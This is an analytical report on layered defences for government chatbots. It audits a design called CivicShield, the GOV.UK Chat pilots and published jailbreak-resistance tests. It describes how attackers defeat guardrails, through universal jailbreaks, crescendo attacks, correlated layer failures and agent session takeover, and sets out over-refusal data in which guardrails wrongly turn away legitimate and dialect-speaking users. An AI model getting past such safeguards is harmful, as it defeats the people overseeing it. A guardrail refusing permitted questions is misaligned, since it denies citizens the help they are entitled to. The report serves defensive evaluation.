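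Elsewhere Patil describes a different rule. Under it, layer 2 can block on its own, but flags from layers 3 to 5 lead to a block only when the risk score passes the high threshold, which was 0.7 in the simulation. A department would have to choose one version and test it.

### How false alarms add up

If any layer can block a question, each one adds its own false alarms. With Patil's estimates for layers 2 to 6 (0.5%, 3.5%, 1%, 2.5% and 0.5%) and independent errors, the share of legitimate questions blocked is

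$$1 - 0.995 \times 0.965 \times 0.99 \times 0.975 \times 0.995 \approx 7.8\%$$

Without the independence assumption, the total false alarm rate could be only slightly higher. It would be 8% if no two layers ever flagged the same question, and 3.5%, the rate of the worst layer, if their errors overlapped completely.

Patil considers 7.8% unacceptable for a public service. He reduces it by assuming that only 30% of the false flags from layers 3, 4 and 5 become blocks and that layer 6 examines only 7.5% of questions. The result is about 2.6%, just under his 3% limit. Almost all of the reduction comes from the 30% figure, which he did not measure. At 40%, the total would be 3.3%.

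The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per question or per conversation. If the system wrongly blocked 2.6% of questions and each error were independent, about 15% of six-question conversations would include at least one wrongful block. The real figure would probably be lower because one person's questions resemble each other, but a low rate per question can still affect many people.

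### The conversations behind the 2.9%

In the simulation, the four layers flagged 13.8% of the benign scenarios and blocked 2.9%, which seems to confirm the estimate. But all 21 blocked scenarios were conversations.

| Benign scenarios | Number | Flagged | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest prompts | 450 | 13.3% | 0% |
| JailbreakBench harmless requests | 100 | 17.0% | 0% |
| Invented single government questions | 20 | 5.0% | 0% |
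| Invented government conversations | 150 | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| All | 720 | 13.8% | 2.9% |

The invented conversations are the closest of these to real use, and the simulated stack blocked one in seven of them. With only 150 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 20%. The fourth row contradicts Patil's inference from the first two rows that legitimate citizen queries are "never blocked". The overall rate is 2.9% only because 570 of the 720 scenarios were single messages. The assumption that 30% of flags become blocks fits neither group, because every flag on a conversation became a block and no flag on a single message did.

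The published rule can account for at most five of the 21 blocks. Layer 2 flagged none of these conversations, and the highest risk score in any of them was 0.276, well below 0.5. The rule could therefore have blocked them only for repeated flags from layer 3, which flagged five of the 150 conversations. Layer 5, the anomaly detector, flagged 16 conversations, the same as the number of remaining blocks.

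The results for single-message attacks follow the same pattern. The published rule can block a single message only when layers 2 and 3 both flag it, so the share blocked shouldn't exceed the share that layer 2 flagged, but in every row the share blocked is higher.

| Single-message attacks | Flagged by layer 2 | Flagged by layer 5 | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
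| Imitations of HarmBench | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Imitations of JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Attacks in disguised text | 45.0% | 35.0% | 75.0% |
| Direct injections | 52.5% | 27.5% | 60.0% |

All six rows match what one would expect if a flag from either layer 2 or layer 5 was enough to trigger a block. The simulation therefore probably counted the anomaly detector's flags as blocks. This inference is based on the published rates and could be checked against the simulation's code, which Patil offers on request.

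Following the published rule would reduce the share of blocked conversations to at most 3.3%, but the chatbot would also answer the HarmBench requests that layer 5 apparently blocked.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most users are honest, so even a fairly accurate stack mostly flags honest people. If $\pi$ is the share of questions that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate (attacks flagged) and $f$ the false alarm rate (legitimate questions flagged), the share of flags that are correct is

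$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts among 26,508 questions in the GOV.UK Chat pilots. At that rate, 10,000 questions would include about 192 attacks. With CivicShield's simulated detection rate of 72.9% and false-positive rate of 13.8%, the stack would flag 140 of those attacks and 1,354 legitimate questions, so about one flag in eleven would be correct.

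This calculation is only illustrative. It combines a British count of attempts with rates from an American simulation whose attacks were mostly of a different kind, and the pilots may have included attacks that nobody noticed. The result is also very sensitive to the false alarm rate.

| Attacks among questions | Detection rate (flagged) | False alarm rate (flagged) | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
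| 1.9% | 72.9% | 13.8% | 1 in 11 |
| 0.1% | 72.9% | 13.8% | 1 in 190 |
| 1.9% | 100% | 13.8% | 1 in 8 |
| 1.9% | 72.9% | 1% | 3 in 5 |

Catching every attack would barely improve the share of correct flags, but reducing false alarms to 1% would make most flags correct.

Tests of other detectors gave similar results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. About 12% of its alerts were correct when all the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 4% when all were deliberately difficult.

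Test sets full of difficult cases can therefore make a detector look worse than it would on ordinary traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends adjusting the false alarm rate to the service's own traffic and calculating results for a range of attack rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. A government assistant could apply its strictest checks to changes of bank details and leave questions about opening hours unchecked.

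*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors by the share of attacks they catch when they flag 1% of harmless text. A department could use the same measure to choose between products, but it should set the threshold on one sample and measure the results on another. Using one sample for both makes a detector look better than it is.

### Over-refusal and the people it affects

Over-refusal means turning away legitimate requests, often because they contain alarming words. Better guardrails can reduce it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guardrail that wrongly flagged 4% of XSTest's safe prompts. CivicShield's layer 3 flagged 13.3% of XSTest, but that figure counts the collection's unsafe prompts as safe, so the true difference between the two guardrails is uncertain.

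Good results on a test set may not carry over to real users. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 above 0.98 in the main test, yet it flagged 31% of 872 harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Adding 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to its training data cut false alarms on similar examples from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. Changing the threshold didn't help enough, because the detector scored many harmless prompts as almost certain attacks.

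Patil proposes training layer 3 on questions about disability, assistive technology and adjustments, so that it doesn't mistake them for attacks. These results suggest using real questions from disabled people, because invented ones might improve the test score without helping anyone.

Over-refusal can also affect some groups more than others:

- *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos.
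- *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the same model refused 42% of prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard American English. Two other models refused almost nothing in either.
- *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found an effect in the other direction. Models evaded far fewer requests when users wrote in a dialect than when they stated their identity outright.
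- *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that false refusals varied with the persona given in the prompt, especially for some groups defined by race, gender or religion. The choice of model mattered more than the persona, and newer models generally refused less, though Google's Gemma models got worse.

These studies measured refusals by the answering models, not by a stack of layers, and none of them tested benefits or tax questions. The choice of model seems to matter most, which is encouraging because a department can change its model. But the worst results come from a small model, and designers often choose small models for guardrails because they are fast. A department should therefore test the guardrail model separately from the one that writes answers, by asking it the same question in different dialects and with different personal details.

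### Computing cost and delay

Patil estimates cost as a multiple of one undefended model call. Layers 1 and 2 add almost nothing, so the cost of the first five layers is the product of his figures for layers 3, 4 and 5:

$$1.2 \times 1.05 \times 1.3 \approx 1.64$$

Layer 6 multiplies this by about four, to 6.55. If 10% of questions reach it, the average is

$$0.9 \times 1.64 + 0.1 \times 6.55 \approx 2.13$$

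These figures are estimates, not measurements. Multiplying the overheads is also odd, because an embedding check doesn't add to the overhead of a later state lookup. Adding them instead gives 1.55 for the first five layers and about 1.95 with consensus, so the conclusion hardly changes.

The share of questions that reach layer 6 has a much larger effect on the average cost. If that share is $f$, the average cost is $1.64(1 + 3f)$. Eligibility questions are supposed to go through consensus. If they made up half of a benefits chatbot's traffic, the average would be about 4.1.

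Patil estimates that the extra computing for 100,000 questions a month costs $1,100 to $5,500, assuming an undefended call costs one to five cents. He calculates that the defences pay for themselves if they prevent one incident costing $10,000 to $100,000 every 2 to 90 months. At a million questions a month, the extra cost is $11,000 to $55,000. His table lists the break-even point as one $10,000 incident a month, but by his figures it should be between 1.1 and 5.5 such incidents a month.

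A larger problem is that his two examples of costly incidents, Air Canada and MyCity, involved wrong answers to ordinary questions. A stack that mainly detects attacks might not have prevented either. The calculation also leaves out the harm to people the system wrongly refuses, and staff time could easily cost more than computing.

Patil aims to add less than 500 milliseconds to each answer, but he hasn't measured the delay. Layers 1 to 5 could probably meet that target. Layer 6 is harder, because a second model has to write an answer and the checkers have to judge the result. If this added five seconds to one in ten questions and nothing noticeable to the rest, the average delay would still be 500 milliseconds. A department should therefore set a limit for the slowest answers as well as the average.

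Some checks can run in parallel. The search for guidance can start before the jailbreak check finishes, as long as the software discards the results if the check fails. Streaming hides some of the delay but makes it harder to check complete answers.

Differences in delay can also help an attacker. Patil notes that a slower reply could reveal that a question activated layer 6, and therefore where the risk threshold lies. Making every reply equally slow would hide this, but every citizen would wait longer. Varying the threshold at random would add less delay, but the system would then treat identical questions differently.

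### A small stack, a full stack and an order of adoption

GOV.UK Chat has fewer layers than CivicShield, but it isn't necessarily cheaper to run. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* and DSIT's official record, language models check the question for jailbreaks, route it, write the answer and check the draft, which suggests four model calls for each full answer. The checks produce very little text, so they should cost less than the answer. The total may well still be higher than the 1.64 calls that Patil estimates for his first five layers, which rely on small models and simple software.

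GOV.UK Chat's check on every answer suits a chatbot that restates public guidance. The full design is more useful for an assistant that can open records or move money.

Patil recommends introducing layers 1 to 4 in the first three to six months and layers 5 to 7 over the next six to twelve, with proof that each phase reduces risk. The evidence favours a different order. Patil's would leave citizens without a route to staff until the second phase, when the new filters may already be turning people away by mistake.

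| Order | Defence | In GOV.UK Chat | When to add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access limits and control over sources | Yes | Before launch |
| 2 | A check on every drafted answer | Yes | Before launch |
| 3 | Jailbreak and subject checks on questions | Yes | Before launch |
| 4 | Refusals that offer another route | Partly, with transfers to staff planned | At launch |
| 5 | Tracking of whole conversations | Not described | After tests on real conversations |
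| 6 | Anomaly detection | Live monitoring, details unpublished | As alerts for staff, without automatic blocks |
| 7 | Consensus between models | Not described | For high-stakes actions, if tests show a gain |

Rate limits and simple text checks cost so little that they can start at launch too. A chatbot that can change records needs staff approval and fresh identity checks in place before it goes live, whatever other layers it has.

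Each new layer should first run in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. Staff can then review a sample and estimate how many citizens the layer would have wrongly refused. When the Government Digital Service changes GOV.UK Chat, it aims to improve at least one of six qualities, including accuracy, answer rate and reputational safety, without harming the others. In simulation, CivicShield's anomaly detector found one additional attack but apparently blocked 16 ordinary conversations, so it would fail that test.

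### Mapping layers to security controls

NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Patil matches CivicShield's layers to controls in 14 of the catalogue's families. For example, he matches capability tokens to access enforcement (AC-3) and the anomaly detector to system monitoring (SI-4).

Such a table helps a department find gaps, assign responsibility for each control and show auditors where to look. It proves only that the designer has linked a component to a requirement, not that anyone has built the component or that it works. The table includes layers 6 and 7, which the simulation left out, and the entry for system monitoring would be the same whether the anomaly detector flagged 1% of honest conversations or half of them.

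Some of the matches are also too generous. Patil matches the risk score to risk assessment (RA-3), but that control requires an organisation to assess the threats to its system and the harm they could cause, which a running score for one user's conversation doesn't do. He also matches safe defaults to contingency planning (CP-2), which requires a plan with named roles and steps for recovery. Refusing to answer when a classifier fails could be one part of such a plan.

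An authorising official needs test results as well as a mapping of controls. For GOV.UK Chat, DSIT lists a data protection assessment, a Secure by Design review and an IT health check, all completed in September 2025. The health check tested the parts of the system that detect and prevent jailbreaks. Such testing is much better evidence of protection than a list of matching controls.

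## How much a whole stack stops

Patil estimates that a crescendo attack, which escalates in small steps, would get past CivicShield about once in 2,200 tries. He also simulated several kinds of attack against only four of the seven layers, which missed 27.1% of them. The 1-in-2,200 estimate comes from a mistaken calculation, and the miss rate depends on which attacks he chose. The GOV.UK Chat pilots and tests of the safeguards on leading commercial models provide evidence from outside the simulation.

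### The multiplication argument

Patil gives each layer a bypass probability, the chance that an attack gets past it. For a crescendo attack he uses 0.30 for semantic screening, 0.15 for state tracking, 0.20 for anomaly detection and 0.05 for staff. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past all four is the product of these numbers, or 0.045%.

This treats staff as if they read every conversation. In practice they mostly see what the software sends them, and Patil's own reason for the 5% is that reviewers catch most *flagged* cases. An attack gets past the three software layers 0.9% of the time, and then no reviewer sees it. If the other 99.1% go to a person who misses 5% of them, the total is

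$$0.009 + 0.991 \times 0.05 \approx 5.9\%$$

That is 130 times Patil's figure. It would be slightly lower if some unflagged attacks concerned critical matters, which go to staff anyway.

If the software blocked every conversation it flagged, only 0.9% of attacks would get through. Sending all flagged conversations to a person instead makes this stack weaker against attacks, but is meant to protect honest citizens whom the software flags by mistake. A compromise is to block a conversation when at least two layers flag it and send it to a person when only one does.

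| Attacks that reviewers miss | Success if every flag goes to a person | Success if two flags block and one goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 6.3% |

Experiments on human review suggest that 5% is too optimistic, so the lower rows are probably more realistic. The compromise depends much less on how good the reviewers are.

The other problem is that layers can fail together. Patil allows for this with a correlation factor $\rho$, which runs from 0 (independent failures) to 1 (complete correlation):

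$$P_{correlated} = P_{independent}^{\,1-\rho} \times P_{worst}^{\,\rho}$$

$P_{worst}$ is the bypass probability of the weakest layer, here 0.30. The results he prints don't match the formula.

| $\rho$ | Result of the formula | Patil's printed figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.3% | 8.2% |

The printed figures are about two to three times too high, so this mistake makes CivicShield look worse than the formula implies.

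The formula is also flawed. An attack that gets past every layer must get past the strictest one. If staff saw every attack and missed only 5%, the combined figure could not exceed 5%, however closely the failures were linked. Yet the formula gives 30% at $\rho = 1$, and the printed 8.2% is also above that limit. Patil calls the formula a heuristic and says his estimates need testing.

The same reasoning gives a more reliable range for the three software layers. If they fail independently, 0.9% of attacks pass all three. If every attack that passes the strictest layer also passes the other two, 15% do. If reviewers check every flag and miss 5% of the flagged attacks, between 5.9% and 19.3% of all attacks would succeed. If they miss 20%, between 20.7% and 32% would.

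Everything above assumes that Patil's bypass probabilities are right, but they are estimates. He compares his results with the success rates above 90% that attackers achieved against single defences. But he estimates that a single layer stops 70% to 95% of attacks, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same attacker. An attacker who got past each of the four layers 90% of the time would get past all four 66% of the time, even if the layers failed independently.

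### Attacks that a layer cannot detect

Multiplying the layers' miss rates also gives the wrong result when a layer never receives the text that contains the attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this by assuming both detection rates and independent failures, so its results don't measure any real system.

| Problem | Model alone | With a check on the question | With a check on the answer too | With a dedicated control added |
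|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 40% | 12% | 6% | Not needed in the example |
| Indirect injection | 80% | 76% | 42% | 4.2%, with a separate model to handle untrusted text |
| Retrieval of documents the user may not see | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2%, with access control on each document |
| Invented facts | 30% | 30% | 30% | 12%, with a check against the sources |

Each percentage is the share of attempts or test questions in which the problem gets through. Three general-purpose layers work well against direct injection because each can detect it. They do nothing to stop unauthorised retrieval, because both the question and the answer may look innocent. The number of layers in a stack is therefore a poor guide to how well it stops a particular attack.

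Patil tabulates which layers cover which attacks and concludes that every attack family has at least three independent layers against it. For crescendo attacks, the table lists semantic screening, state tracking, anomaly detection and staff. The first three depend on interpreting language, and staff get most of their cases from those three. The table records what he designed each layer to do, and he tested only part of it.

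### Shared features and shared failures

Patil also offers a theoretical reason to expect low correlation. Each layer bases its verdict on certain features of the input, such as character patterns or an embedding. He defines the overlap between two layers as

$$\omega = \frac{MI(\phi_1;\phi_2)}{\min(H(\phi_1),\,H(\phi_2))}$$

$\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the features the two layers use. Mutual information, $MI$, measures how much one set of features reveals about the other, and entropy, $H$, measures how much a set varies. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are unrelated and 1 if one completely determines the other.

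He proposes that the correlation between two layers' failures is at most $\omega$ plus a small term for attacks that defeat any kind of detector. He argues that CivicShield's layers overlap little because they come from different fields, including network security, biology and aviation.

He measured neither the overlap nor the correlation. The general idea is sensible, since two layers that look at unrelated things are less likely to fail on the same input. But layers inspired by different fields can still use the same features. In the simulation, layers 4 and 5 both relied heavily on layer 3's scores or embeddings.

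The formula that Patil derives from the proposition is wrong as well. For two layers with bypass probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it says that the chance of getting past both is at most

$$p_1 p_2 \, e^{\,\omega h}, \qquad h = \sqrt{p_1 p_2 (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a department installs the same filter twice, and the filter misses 20% of attacks. The overlap is 1 and $h$ is 0.16, so the formula gives a maximum of 4.7% for the share of attacks that get past both copies. The true share is 20%, because the second copy misses exactly what the first one missed. The formula's limit is wrong in the simplest case of common-mode failure, so it can't justify multiplying the layers' bypass probabilities.

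### What the simulated stack stopped

The simulation tested layers 2 to 5 against 716 attacks. The layers blocked 210 (29.3%), flagged 312 without blocking them (43.6%) and missed 194 (27.1%). The results depend heavily on the type of attack.

| Attacks | Number | Blocked | Flagged but not blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections, disguised text and multi-turn attacks | 150 | 84.7% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
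| Harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench | 516 | 14.0% | 52.5% | 33.5% |
| Patil's imitations of those requests | 50 | 22.0% | 52.0% | 26.0% |
| All | 716 | 29.3% | 43.6% | 27.1% |

CivicShield did very well on the attacks it is mainly meant to stop, but Patil wrote all 150 of them. The public collections are more independent but have little to do with benefits or taxes. Neither set of attacks shows how the stack would perform against attacks that other people designed for a government chatbot.

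Patil prefers the flag rate of 72.9% as the headline figure because a flag brings in layers 6 and 7. Until someone tests those layers, the simulation shows only that between 27.1% and 70.7% of these attacks would get past the stack. The lower figure assumes that layers 6 and 7 stop every flagged attack, and the higher one assumes that they stop none.

The defences blocked all 40 crescendo attacks in the simulation. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because 40 successes in a row are also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%. Patil would need to run about 6,700 crescendo attacks without a miss to confirm a rate of 0.045%.

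The published rates allow a rough check on whether the layers failed independently. If they did, the number of attacks missed by every layer would be close to the total number of attacks multiplied by each layer's miss rate.

| Attacks | Number | Expected misses if independent | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 40 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Attacks in disguised text | 20 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Multi-turn attacks that mix several methods | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |
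| HarmBench | 416 | 101 | 120 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 52 | 53 |
| Imitations of the two collections | 50 | 10.7 | 13 |

Every row had more misses than expected. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the HarmBench result is clear. Layer 3 missed 121 requests, and layer 5 flagged 16.8% of the whole collection. If the two layers failed independently, layer 5 would have caught about 20 of those 121, but it caught only one.

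The mixed attacks are a better test of whether the layers fail independently, because all four layers had a chance to catch them. Multiplying the layers' miss rates predicts that about one in 140 would get through, but two of the 20 did. With only 20 attacks, the true rate is very uncertain, but two misses would be unlikely if the layers were independent.

### The small-model pilot

Getting past the filters doesn't guarantee success, because the chatbot's model may still refuse. To estimate how often it would, Patil took a random 30 of the missed attacks and sent them to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. It answered 26 and refused four. He applied that rate to all 194 missed attacks:

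$$\frac{194 \times 0.867}{716} = 23.5\%$$

The small sample gives a range of 19.0% to 25.7%. (Patil gives the number of missed attacks as 204 in one place, but 194 matches his results by category.)

He calls 23.5% an upper bound because stronger models refuse more often. They do, but the calculation also assumes that every flagged attack fails, including the 312 that the stack didn't block. If TinyLlama answered those at the same rate and layers 6 and 7 stopped none of them, 61% of all attacks would succeed.

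The pilot provides little evidence about chatbots that run on current models. TinyLlama is small and has had little safety training, while a leading model would refuse most plainly worded harmful requests without any extra layers. Refusal rates can improve greatly even between versions from one company. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

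Patil also identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot". A rambling, useless answer therefore counted as a success for the attacker, and a partial refusal could be counted as either a refusal or a successful attack.

Patil didn't send the flagged and blocked attacks to TinyLlama, so the pilot lacks the most useful comparison, which is how many of them the model would have refused anyway. A filter may mostly catch blunt requests that a good model would refuse on its own. Adding the filter to such a model would then stop far fewer additional attacks than its detection rate suggests.

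Patil wrote or collected all the attacks in the simulation in advance, and nobody reworded one after seeing it fail. Attackers who do adapt have defeated most published defences, so the stack would probably stop a much smaller share of a determined attacker's attempts than it did in the simulation.

### 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts by users of GOV.UK Chat in two pilots, one on the web with 10,136 users and one in the app with 641. It reported that the guardrails stopped them all. Lloyd (2026) likewise stated in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the system had prevented every attempt in the October 2025 pilot.

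If each attempt had the same chance $p$ of success, the probability of no successes in 508 attempts would be $(1-p)^{508}$. That probability falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.59%. The result therefore supports a success rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence, for similar attempts by a similar mix of users.

That limit assumes the attempts were independent. If 50 people made all 508 and each kept repeating one trick, the results would provide about as much evidence as 50 independent attempts, and the limit would rise to about 6%. The Government Digital Service hasn't published how many people were involved.

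It also assumes that staff would have noticed a successful jailbreak. If the 508 were mainly questions that failed the jailbreak check described in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, they would include few successful jailbreaks, because an attack usually has to pass that check to succeed. The records would instead show successful attacks as ordinary questions.

Human review could have found some of these cases, but in the web pilot staff scored the answers to only 4.5% of the questions. If they chose these questions at random and would have recognised any successful jailbreak, they would still have had a 5% chance of finding none of 64 successes. Together with the 508 stopped attempts, 64 successes would mean a success rate of about 11%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a review of this size couldn't rule it out.

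The app pilot had a much larger review, covering answers to 1,338 of its 2,670 questions. However, the team chose only questions within the service's scope, which would exclude many jailbreak attempts.

The team could still get better evidence by reading a random sample of stored answers that passed every check. If 3,000 such answers contained no successful jailbreak, the rate would probably be below one in 1,000. A newer model could screen the rest, although it might share some of the original check's weaknesses.

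Pilot users are also a weak test of what a skilled attacker could do. At one message a minute, a single person could make 508 attempts in eight and a half hours. The pilots' attempts came from an unknown number of people, most of whom probably gave up quickly.

Expert testing fills some of this gap. The AI Security Institute and the IT health check both found the chatbot resilient overall, but DSIT doesn't say how many attacks the testers tried, how long they spent or whether any succeeded. "Resilient" could mean that no attack worked in a week of testing, or that a few worked and the team fixed the weaknesses.

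The testers weren't fully independent either. In November 2024, DSIT described the institute as part of the same department as the Government Digital Service. Lloyd said the team had worked with the institute and Anthropic on both the guardrails and the testing. People who know a system well are good at finding its weaknesses, but the public would have more reason to trust a result from testers who had no part in building it.

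### How long other layered safeguards lasted

AI companies also use layers to stop people from misusing their models. They typically train the model to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers that monitor questions and answers. Outside experts have tested these safeguards harder than anyone is known to have tested a government chatbot. These experts usually look for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests.

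The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the effort required had risen sharply. For biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to break one leading model, while a model released six months later took more than seven hours and a new method.

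In 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. To make this estimate, FAR.AI's testers broke known jailbreaks into parts and used software to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts.

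| System | Field | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, tested by the institute | Biology | 10 minutes of expert time |
| Leading model released six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 | All the fields FAR.AI tested | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not broken down in the summary | Less than $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | All the fields FAR.AI tested | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

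The hours and dollars aren't comparable, but both show that good layers can make attacks take far more time or money. Choosing the right model may therefore protect a department more than adding another filter to a weak one. Capability is a poor guide to that choice, since the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks.

FAR.AI's figures describe a low-effort attacker using automated tools. For some models, an expert who learned from each result found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 may illustrate the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, and FAR.AI found none in GPT-5.6 Sol. But Callahan (2026) reported in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* that the institute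 had found some. If that news report is right, experts found universal jailbreaks in a model that had withstood a large automated test.

Automated attacks are improving too. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A benefits chatbot may be easier to break than these results suggest. Companies apply their strongest safeguards to requests about biological weapons, and the institute often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on other subjects. A screenshot of a single bad answer can also harm a public body, and getting one bad answer takes less work than finding a universal jailbreak.

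A successful attack on a chatbot that only restates guidance gains the attacker very little. A 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is more relevant to assistants that take actions. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers combined ordinary software flaws with an attack on the model, and in about half of their attempts they could take remote control of the agent's session or impersonate the user. Testers who checked only the language filters would probably have missed this route. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

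### Testing a whole stack

Patil proposes a much better test than the one he ran, with all the attack families, human testers, questions from citizens and an ablation (switching off layers to see what changes). For a seven-layer stack, the basic ablation needs nine versions of the chatbot: the full stack, the model with no layers, and seven that each lack one layer. Testing every pair of layers would add 21 more.

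Testing the chatbot with no layers is essential because it shows which attacks the model refuses on its own. Removing one layer at a time from the full stack then shows what each adds to the rest. A layer that flags 90% of attacks does not increase the total stopped if the other layers stop the same ones.

Testers should record every layer's result on every attack, even after an earlier layer has blocked it. Otherwise they can't tell how often the later layers would have missed the blocked attacks. Suppose two layers each miss 20% of 500 attacks. If they fail independently, about 20 attacks should get past both. If 60 do, the correlation between their failures is about 0.5, and the department should look for what those 60 have in common.

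The ordinary conversations should come from real citizens who have agreed to their use, or from records that the department may lawfully use for testing. Testers need them to measure false alarms, and can also make the attack tests more realistic by hiding attacks in conversations that match the ordinary ones in length and subject, so that a layer can't score well just by flagging long conversations. The set should include conversations in other languages and from people who use assistive technology.

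Adaptive testers need to know how the stack works, since a public service can't count on keeping its design secret. They should be able to open new sessions, reword failed attacks and plant text in a test copy of the document index. If the chatbot can take actions, they should attack the surrounding software as well. Telling some of them which layer stopped each attempt would also help. A real attacker wouldn't normally know this, but it makes a few weeks of testing a better substitute for the months an attacker could spend probing.

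A fixed set of attacks can make a layer look more useful than it is. Suppose removing the perimeter filter lets 20 old attacks through. If an adaptive attacker could reword them to get past the filter in ten minutes, the filter would add only ten minutes of delay. To measure that, testers have to spend equal time adapting their attacks to each version of the stack. At 40 hours per version, the nine versions would take 360 hours, or about nine working weeks for one person. A department that can't spare that much time could test only two versions, the full stack and one without its most expensive or disruptive layers.

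Before testing starts, someone outside the development team should define a successful attack, for example as one that produces an answer containing a false payment address or another person's data. People should judge the doubtful answers, because searching for refusal phrases is too crude. The results should include the number of attempts, the hours until the first success and how many further requests the same method worked on. If none of 300 varied and independent attacks succeeded, the success rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 1%.

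The test has to cover the version that citizens will use, including any late fixes. Whenever the model or a guardrail changes, the team should rerun the old attacks and give testers time to find new ones. OpenAI describes doing both for Astra. A department could publish the number of attempted attacks, the number that succeeded and the hours spent testing without revealing any working attack. The public would learn far more from these figures than from a statement that a chatbot is resilient.
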